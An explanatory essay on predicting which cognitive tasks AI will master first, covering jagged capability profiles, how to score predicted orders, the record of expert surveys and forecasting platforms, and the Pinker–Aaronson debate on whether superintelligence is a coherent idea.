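# Predicting which cognitive tasks AI will master first, and why such forecasts slide into science fiction

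## What does it mean to predict which task AI will master first?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often about the capability order, the sequence in which AI systems master different tasks. A forecaster might predict that AI will translate contracts before it negotiates them, or prove theorems before it folds laundry. A task here means a kind of work with inputs, outputs and a standard for success, whether as narrow as reading a chest X-ray or as broad as running a company. Schools, employers, governments and AI developers act on beliefs about this order when they decide what to teach, whom to hire or which dangers to prepare for. No accepted theory explains what makes a task easy or hard for an AI system, so these beliefs rest mostly on surveys, analogies and rules of thumb.

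### Order, date and effect

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) guesses that an AI system might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904, and still lose to the best human at selling business software. This guess predicts the order in which AI will master the two tasks, theoretical physics before software sales, but not the dates.

A forecast of dates gives a year for each task as well as an order, and the years can be wrong even when the order is right. If someone expects AI to master physics in 2030 and sales in 2034, but it masters them in 2040 and 2044, the order is right and both dates are ten years off. Conversely, if two tasks are forecast for 2030 and 2031, but AI masters the first in 2031 and the second in 2030, each date is off by only a year and the order is wrong. Expert surveys usually ask for years, so readers have to sort the answers to get an order.

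A forecast of effect is about what changes in the world once a machine can do the task. The effect can trail far behind the ability, as it has in driving. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and runs about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). People in the United States drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total since it began is less than a hundredth of one percent of what they drive in one year. Officials in some of the country's largest cities have been reluctant to let the cars in, citing traffic disruption and lost jobs, and no measurement of driving skill would have predicted their reluctance.

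The effect of AI also depends on how people divide up the work. Coey uses a toy model that multiplies together the quality of each step to get a project's output. Suppose a project has two steps, which an AI system does at quality 0.9 and 0.2 and a person at 0.5 and 0.8. The AI system alone produces 0.18 and the person alone 0.40. If a manager gives the first step to the AI system and the second to the person, the output is 0.72. The abilities are the same in all three cases, so a correct forecast of them would not be enough to predict the effect.

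### When can a machine drive?

To predict when AI will master tasks, or in what order, people must be able to tell when it has mastered one. Mastery means performing a task at a stated level of quality, reliability and cost. Whether AI has mastered driving, for example, depends on the level set for each of these.

Mastering a task like driving requires reliability, which a short demonstration can't establish. A car that crashes once in 10,000 miles will finish a 100-mile demonstration without incident about 99 times in 100, so it would look finished to a passenger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one in roughly 246,000 miles, and Waymo's cars had 1.28, or one in about 781,000. The demonstration car would crash about 25 times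 as often as the human drivers. Some other tasks need only one success. Coey points out that a single correct proof settles a mathematical question however many attempts failed before it.

Even the number of failures depends on how a failure is defined. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that IIHS researchers started with 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government, some as minor as a scraped underside. They judged that only 22% would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. For Waymo's cars in driverless mode, this left 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles.

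A forecast also has to specify which human drivers the machine must beat. The human crash rate is an average over everyone on the road, including drivers who, as the IIHS president put it, "can be impaired or drowsy". A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive professional. Critics cited by Infobae go further, arguing that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an ordinary fleet that includes old vehicles mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Crash rates also leave out cost, so a company could have the safest cars in the country while losing money on every trip. "AI can drive at any cost" and "AI can drive for what a human driver charges" are therefore separate claims that may come true years apart.

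Setting matters as much. Waymo's cars are "Level 4" vehicles, which need no human supervision but operate only in certain places and conditions. Even within those limits, their crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, although the IIHS warned that the Austin sample was small. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Human drivers meet such sites routinely and get through most of them.

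Someone who predicted in 2010 that machines would drive by 2020 can cite the driverless service Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But if the prediction meant driving on any public road in any weather, it has not come true. Both readings are reasonable, so such forecasts can be compared only if forecasters say beforehand which level of driving they mean.

### How current systems learn, and how people test them

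Most forecasts made today concern **language models**. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing one of these, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Many current models also accept images.

**Pretraining** is the long first stage of making a language model. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the text better. The model learns skills such as translation and arithmetic because they help with prediction, not because developers program them in. How well it learns them depends partly on what the text contained.

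In **reinforcement learning**, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is easiest to apply when a computer can do the grading, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

A **chain of thought** is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to make this working more useful. Longer chains often raise accuracy but always use more computation, so a model may master a task when given enough computation and fail it when given less.

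A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It stands in for a task and can be a poor substitute. A model's score also depends on the software it runs in. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it ran inside specialised supporting software, but 62.7% in the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers use for every model. The organisers also cautioned that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, which is another form of the Phoenix problem.

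### A jagged profile

The order in which AI masters tasks matters because AI systems improve unevenly, rather than mastering every task at about the same time. The result is a jagged profile, a mix of abilities far above and far below human level in a single system.

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model, which now has a successor, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. They included a question only if three people, working independently, all answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions overall and 27.5% of those that involved counting. No other model scored higher on either measure. A question counted as solved if any one of three tries was right. Under that rule, a model with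 an even chance on each independent try would pass 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all three tries had to be right.

The contrast looks starker than it is because Su and colleagues, after checking the questions on people, removed those that current models already found easy. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) drew on 55 existing benchmarks instead. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting, against 94.0 for people, and 92.5 on mathematical problems with pictures, against 78.7 for people. In this fairer comparison the model is still worse than people at counting, but by only 11 points. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, appears to be uneven in a different way. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

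In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. They cap extreme values so that one far superhuman score does not dominate the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, which was 1.50 for this model. The index fell to 0.91 for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the visual score improved much more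 than the mathematical one.

Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The scores also depend heavily on whom the model is compared with. The mathematics score is relative to expert humans, and the puzzle score is relative to people in general. If the mathematics score were also relative to the general public, the same model's mathematical peak would be much higher and its profile more jagged.

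They tentatively suggest that more varied pretraining data might make a model's capabilities more even across tasks, while reinforcement learning on specific goals might make them less even. If that is right, the order in which AI masters tasks depends partly on what developers choose to train for, so a forecaster has to predict those choices too.

### Scoring a predicted order

Once enough tasks have fallen, anyone can check a predicted order against the actual one. The usual measure is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A perfect prediction scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and guesses at random average 0. Spearman's version, the most common, uses the difference *d* between each task's predicted and actual rank. For *n* tasks with no ties,

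rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master five tasks in the order A, B, C, D, E, and it masters them in the order C, A, E, B, D. The tasks' predicted ranks, listed in the order AI mastered them, are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4.

| Task | Predicted rank | Actual rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
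| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squares sum to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 6×14/(5×24) = 0.3, which is only slightly better than chance. AI could master five tasks in 120 different orders, and 41 of those would give this forecaster 0.3 or more. A random guess would therefore score at least as well about a third of the time, so a good score on a short list is weak evidence of skill.

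The formula does not include years, so the score stays the same if AI masters every task a decade later than forecast. That is appropriate for a measure of order, but the formula also penalizes a forecast equally for swapping two adjacent tasks whether AI mastered them a week or ten years apart.

The level of mastery, on the other hand, matters a great deal. Suppose task E is driving, and it came third because a taxi service in a few cities counted as success. If success instead requires driving on any public road in any weather, driving drops to last, B and D each move up a place, the squared rank differences sum to 6 and the correlation rises to 0.7. The same forecast now looks rather good instead of mediocre, so whoever scores it has to fix the level for each task before the results come in.

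### Ranking tasks that nobody has automated

This works only in hindsight. Tasks that no machine has mastered have no actual ranks yet, so the forecaster has to estimate them using some account of what makes a task difficult. The account that most readily comes to mind is how hard the task feels to a person.

People do seem to reason this way, even when they can see a system's results. In experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI. When a system fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it is poor in general. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected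 19,000 examples of people inferring, from what a model had got right or wrong, where else it would succeed. The inferences followed consistent patterns but were unreliable. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with.

These studies concern existing systems, whose failures anyone can look up. A forecaster ranking future tasks has less evidence and more reason to judge the tasks by how hard they feel to people. Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa, is the best-known warning against doing this.

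A more basic problem is that a task's difficulty depends on who or what is attempting it. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), the best language models solved all 80 programming problems in Python, which is abundant in their training data. On the same problems in deliberately obscure programming languages, the best result was 11.2%. Some of that drop may come from the languages themselves, which are awkward for people too, but difficulty also depended on the form of the problems and what the models had already learned. A person's sense of effort reflects a human brain and a human education, so a forecaster who ranks tasks by it needs a reason to think the order of difficulty will be the same for a machine with a different history.

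## How well have experts predicted the order?

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems learn, so they might rank tasks better than people who go by how hard a task feels. The longest record of their forecasts comes from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, asked researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The milestones range from winning at the video game Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems. AI has met enough of them to test the forecasts.

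### How the surveys work

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of the survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences; 352 replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a second round with nearly identical questions, to which 738 of about 4,271 researchers replied.

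Respondents estimated when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Some were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a year for each, while others were given three dates and supplied the probabilities. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

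Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, which kept the survey to about 12 minutes. Of the 352 people who responded in 2016, between 24 and 52 judged each milestone. The forecast for the computer game StarCraft rests on 24 opinions.

### What the wording does to the answers

In a 2016 survey, some respondents were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was 2061. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their forecast was 2138. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in 2023 (2047 against 2116) and could not explain it. Perhaps thinking first about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, made people more cautious about all occupations.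 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives dates of 2042 and 2098 for the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

A change of wording can change the predicted order because it doesn't move every task by the same amount. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the two forms of question for ten milestones. People who gave probabilities forecast later dates than people who gave years for five milestones, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

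In at least one case, the predicted order of two tasks depends on which answers one uses. Respondents who supplied years expected AI to write a good history essay in seven years and a simple sorting program in Python in ten. The published forecasts, which combine answers to both forms of the question, are 9.6 years for the essay and 8.2 for the program. AI mastered the program first, so only the published forecasts had the order right.

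Researchers who disagreed about dates largely agreed about order. Respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years, while those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30. Yet both groups, and those who had studied in Europe, expected machines to take much longer to outperform surgeons than truck drivers or shop assistants, and longest to outperform AI researchers. They may have agreed because they knew the same facts or shared the same intuitions.

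### Grading the 2016 forecasts

The essayist Scott Alexander graded both rounds in June 2023, with the help of three judges, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table below gives ten of the 32 milestones. Each forecast is the year by which the median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Alexander's grade, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
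| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | met in 2019 |
| Beat the best human players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2021.5 | 2027 | not met |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades in secondary school | 2023 | 2025 | met in 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | met in 2021 |
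| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2026 | 2027 | not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | not met |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2046 | 2032 | not met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | not met |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | not met |

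The 2016 forecasts looked unbiased. By Alexander's count, six were too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range. The exception was Angry Birds, where AI had not beaten people by the time respondents were confident it would.

Rethink Priorities, which graded the same round in February 2023, tested the predicted order separately from the dates. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, which worsened to 0.31 when Rethink Priorities shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. Shuffling changes only which forecast goes with which task, so the gap is evidence that the experts knew something about the order. The evidence is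 modest because Rethink Priorities tried only one random shuffle and rounded most of the probabilities down to 10% or 50%.

Comparing milestones in pairs gives a similar result. Alexander graded 11 milestones from the 2016 round as met and 21 as not met, which makes 231 pairs of one met and one unmet milestone. The experts had given both milestones the same date in 57 of these pairs. In the rest, they had expected the met milestone first in 115 pairs and second in 59, so they were right about twice as often as they were wrong.

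### The 2022 round

Six years later, the same questions produced much worse forecasts. Nine milestones came earlier than the respondents expected and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

Some of these failed forecasts were for tasks AI had already done. The poker program Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019, and AI had met the Python milestone in 2021. Grace kept both on the list so that the two rounds would match. The median respondent put poker in 2027 and Python in 2025. A researcher who sees an old achievement on a list of future ones might reasonably assume the question is about something harder, so these errors are weak evidence of ignorance.

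Five other milestones don't have this problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met all five. They included answering factual questions better than an expert with internet access, and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. If experts guessed at random, the rank correlation for *n* tasks would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). For 32 tasks this is 0.18, so random guessing would often produce a correlation of about 0.1 or 0.2. Comparing tasks in pairs gives a similar result. Pairing each of the five ChatGPT milestones with each of the 23 that Alexander's 2022 table marks as unmet gives 115 pairs. The experts put 44 in the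 right order and 40 in the wrong order, and tied 31. Adding the history essay, which AI managed in 2023, improves the count to 65 right and 41 wrong.

These figures are weak evidence. Few milestones had been met, and most of those involved text or code. ChatGPT met five of them on one day, so those five are closer to a single observation than to five. The 23 unmet milestones had no actual ranks yet, and the graders knew only that they would come later than the ones already met.

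The grades are partly a matter of judgment. Alexander counts the history essay milestone as met, but Rethink Priorities does not. A reader of the Rethink post had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but below the high grade the milestone requires. Rethink's grader judged that AI had met 10 milestones, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15, and changed two verdicts after publication. Alexander is also inconsistent about human-level speech transcription and building a 3D model of a scene from a video, which he lists as met when he grades the 2016 forecasts but as unmet when he grades the 2022 ones. Leaving both out of the ChatGPT comparison hardly changes the result, which becomes 42 pairs right and 36 wrong.

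The definition of "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a laboratory may be able to reach a milestone but choose not to try, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it could. Angry Birds has had its own AI competition, so some people have tried, but the best-funded laboratories have had little reason to enter. If one of those laboratories could have built a winning program within a year, the graders were wrong to mark the experts' Angry Birds forecast as a miss. In her *FAQ* on the surveys' methodology, Grace asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates and not to act on the exact numbers.

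### Which tasks came in the wrong order

By mid-2023 AI could write simple Python programs and explain its moves in a game, both of which the 2016 respondents had expected in 2026. It had not met four milestones that they expected sooner: StarCraft and Angry Birds (both 2020), laundry (2021.5) and telephone banking (2022). The predicted order was therefore reversed in all eight pairings of a met milestone with an unmet one. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern across the whole list: AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and code and behind them in games and robotics.

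The mathematical milestones have probably added more reversals since then. In 2016 the respondents placed the Putnam contest second to last of the 32, some 30 years after laundry. AI has very probably reached that milestone already, about 25 years before the 2016 forecast and close to the 2022 one, since the survey required only that a leading laboratory could do it within a year. The evidence is indirect. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's research-level problems, but FrontierMath mostly checks final answers, while the Putnam marks written proofs. The theorem milestone is harder to judge, because it requires a system to routinely choose which theorems are worth proving as well as prove them, and a score on problems set by other people doesn't test that choice.

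Robot demonstrations tend to leave out the details needed to judge whether mathematics also overtook the physical milestones. A robot that folds a shirt on video meets the laundry milestone only if it keeps pace with an ordinary shop employee. Alexander's list changes this standard to folding as well as "the best humans". The Lego milestone covers any set and rules out specialised hardware, and the running milestone requires a two-legged robot to race the fastest human runners on streets. For the novel milestone, sales depend on marketing and the author's name, so a machine could write a book good enough for the best-seller list that never appears on it.

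### Years as a measure of how hard a task sounds

Alexander tries to explain why similar experts did well in 2016 and badly in 2022. He suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded rather than estimating a date. A researcher who has never thought about how long a task will take may say five years to mean "difficult but within reach" and fifty to mean "remote". An older version of the idea is Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that people always predict that transformative AI is about 30 years away.

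If experts give the same number of years whenever they are asked, the forecast date for each task should have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds. If they had real dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates should not have moved. An answer of "six years" means 2022 when given in 2016 and 2028 when given in 2022. If AI then meets the milestone in 2023, the earlier forecast is off by one year and the later one by five, though neither forecaster knew more than the other.

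The forecast for the median milestone moved three years later, exactly halfway. The average moved only about one year later, because three tasks that had seemed remote came much closer: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and the best-selling novel by 14. A fixed sense of difficulty cannot explain those three shifts. Researchers changed their minds about how hard the tasks were, and their new forecast for the Putnam was more accurate.

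The median also doesn't show two distinct groups. Twelve milestones moved five years or more, roughly as Alexander's hypothesis predicts. Another eight moved exactly one year, from 2026 to 2027, because the respondents had replaced "ten years" with "five years". Round numbers are common in both lists. In 2016, 15 of the 32 forecasts were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead.

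Rounding limits what we can learn from the surveys about order. When half the tasks on a list have the same forecast, the experts have not said which of them comes first. But rounding does not prove that people were reporting a feeling, since careful forecasters round too, and the question was "how many years until", which invites a number of years rather than a date.

The 2023 round is a cleaner test because only a year had passed since the previous one, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared in that time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that the predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 of the 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If experts had kept each task the same number of years away, every date would have moved one year later. Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers in 2019 and also found several near-term milestones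 closer than in 2016, although AI Impacts warns that changes in wording make much of the comparison unreliable. The headline forecast, for machines that outperform people at every task, does not fit Platt's thirty years either. It was 45 years ahead in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

So researchers do change their forecasts in response to events, at least large ones, but they still place research among the last tasks AI will master. In 2023 they expected six of 39 tasks to take more than ten years. One was manual, wiring a new house (17 years). The other five were kinds of research: working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12), replicating a machine-learning paper (12), writing one (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). When respondents named an occupation that machines would take over last, the most common category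 was their own, "Computer and Mathematical".

### Forecasting platforms and standing panels

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so people with a record of accurate predictions might do better. On the website Metaculus, thousands of volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, and the site gives more weight to those who have done well. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only past frequency. If something has happened *s* times in *n* opportunities, the formula gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it happens next time. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Its forecasters therefore know something about AI, but their advantage there is about 30% smaller,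 perhaps because the AI questions were harder.

These scores concern single events, not the order of tasks. Two popular Metaculus questions come closer, because each is about when one system will be able to do a particular group of tasks. One group includes a university entrance test and video games, and the other includes expert-level questions and assembling a Lego set. Alexander notes that the two forecasts have more or less risen and fallen together. Forecasters seem to have been reacting to AI progress in general rather than to progress on either group, and forecasts that don't distinguish between tasks can't show which AI will master first.

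In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives reasons why AI forecasts may be unreliable. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions and adjusting, which they can rarely do when questions take ten years to resolve. Short-term questions reward forecasters for predicting little change, but that habit fails when something large happens, and AI has produced several large surprises.

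*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. Early on, the institute had to correct a post titled *Introducing LEAP*, which had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had predicted that 23% of its own members would describe the state of AI that way in 2030, which is a forecast of opinions rather than of an event.

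Benchmarks avoid that ambiguity, since anyone can look up the score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the institute's experts saw an even chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 2026 score was on the research-level problems, so it doesn't test this forecast directly, but a model that can solve the harder problems has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier ones, about four years ahead of the forecast.

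Experts who underestimate AI's progress in mathematics can still predict the order correctly if they underestimate its progress in everything else by as much. It is disputed whether they have done so. The same report says experts disagree about whether the gains in reasoning will carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields. They also disagree about mathematics itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the institute about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI will solve one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

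## Why do these forecasts slide into science fiction?

Respondents to the expert surveys had to give a year or a probability for a defined milestone, but public arguments about AI are usually less specific. One person describes a machine that can do everything, another describes one that will always lack some human ability, and the audience decides which sounds more believable. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the value of such descriptions, and their exchange contains most of the points people still make on either side.

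### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but made silly mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected the mistakes, and Steven Pinker wrote an essay on whether bigger models would stop making them. Aaronson published the essay and his reply on his blog in June 2022, in a post titled *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

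Pinker thinks "general intelligence" is meaningless when applied to machines. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever basketball strategy for a team trying to win would be stupid if the team were trying to lose, and it may work under professional rules but fail under college ones. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets" rather than one machine that does everything, since even the best possible driver need not be any good at babysitting. Pinker admitted that his intuitions about what a network like GPT-3 could do had been wrong, but he thought people were mistaking their amazement for an analysis of where the technology was going.

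Aaronson conceded that he had no definition of general intelligence. Instead, he gave the example of a machine that thinks what Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, nothing rules out such a machine, since it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way, but he wanted one clear case of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, so that the only question left would be whether engineers could build it. He said nobody knew, and that someone could consistently believe it would take thousands of years.

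Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant only at some things. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving the same advice in seconds. He also pointed out that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, searching a thousand times faster extends the search to theories only about ten symbols longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Science also depends on experiments, and clinical trials and particle accelerators don't run faster when scientists think faster.

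In the blog's comments, Aaronson answered the point about search by arguing that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's gift for finding short cuts among theories, so the extra speed multiplies that gift rather than a blind search. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the point about experiments, which is useful to a forecaster. Other things being equal, AI should solve problems whose data already exist before problems that need years of new measurements. Little else in the first round helps predict the order in which AI will master tasks.

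### Superpowers and nuclear vacuum cleaners

Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from the correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. A month later, Aaronson opened a second round of the debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, with a question from the writer Sarah Constantin, who asked why a machine couldn't have far more *g* than people do if *g* measures something real in them. Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people but doesn't explain how thinking works, just as a magazine's overall rating of a car doesn't explain how engines work. Simple programs of the 1970s could already beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but that didn't help anyone build a driverless car.

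Pinker then compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman, but nobody will ever meet him because he is "defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work". Machines can fly and see X-rays, but they do so through separate technologies, not a single mechanism called "superpower". Pinker's other example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner that people predicted in the 1960s. No law of physics forbids one, but we still don't have it because it would be very hard to make and of doubtful use.

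Aaronson asked his readers to imagine a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask what one "superpower" could enable all of these. The answer is general-purpose computing, because each task comes down to processing symbols. The sceptic's doubts would have been sound advice to engineers with a century of work ahead, but they would not have proved that the device made no sense.

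Aaronson had been that sceptic himself. In a comment that appears in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he says he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had ridiculed the idea that faster computers would bring human-level AI, because he thought researchers might need centuries or millennia to work out how to use the speed.

The vacuum cleaner and the computer are both fair examples, but neither man could tell beforehand which one superintelligence would resemble. Pinker is right to ask for a mechanism, but the nineteenth-century sceptic could not have named the computer's mechanism either, since Alan Turing described it only in 1936. When nobody knows how a machine would work, forecasters have no good grounds for saying whether it is coming.

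### An argument that supports every order

For any ability, someone can describe, without contradiction, an AI system that has it or one that lacks it, however capable the system is otherwise. A person can imagine AI that proves theorems but can't fold a shirt, or the reverse. For ten tasks, there are 1,024 combinations of tasks mastered and not mastered, and 3,628,800 orders in which AI could master them. A novelist could write a consistent story about almost any of these. Evidence favours one order over another only if that evidence would be more likely under that order. People could imagine both orders whichever turned out to be true, so being able to imagine one isn't evidence for it over the other.

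Logic excludes some orders in which AI could master tasks. A system that plays chess well can make legal moves, so it can't master the game before the rules. But among the tasks people argue about, one seldom includes another so clearly.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, quotes a definition of science fiction in which the invention at the centre of a story must be imaginable in the story's world but need not be able to exist. Forecasters slide into science fiction when they show only that their predictions are internally consistent. The lack of a theory makes this easy, because no accepted result contradicts the predictions. Grba adds that vague terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, leave room for almost any claim.

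It helps to separate four claims that people often run together when they say AI "could" do something.

- **The capability is conceivable.** Someone can describe it without contradiction. A perpetual motion machine passes this test.
- **It is physically possible.** The laws of nature allow it. They forbid perpetual motion but not, as far as anyone knows, a working simulation of Einstein's brain.
- **It is reachable by known methods.** Engineers could get there with more money, data or computation, and without a new discovery. Nobody can say this about the simulated Einstein.
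- **It is next.** AI will master it before the other tasks under discussion. Even a reachable task may have to wait forever if, like vacuuming with nuclear power, nobody wants it enough to pay.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the claims further down the list. Pinker and Aaronson disagreed partly because they used the word "coherent" differently. Aaronson used it for anything we could recognise if we saw it, while Pinker used it for things that could physically exist. After noticing this, they still disagreed about when such a machine might come and whether anyone would have reason to build it, and neither question has a philosophical answer.

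### What the brain proves

The most common reason for believing that AI can master a task is that people already do it with their brains, which are physical objects, so no law of nature prevents a physical object from doing it. Extending this existence proof to computers requires another premise, that whatever the brain does to produce the behaviour is a computation a digital machine could also carry out. Aaronson states this premise openly. Grba points out that it is popular among AI scientists, but that others regard intelligence as a biological phenomenon that may not transfer to a different material.

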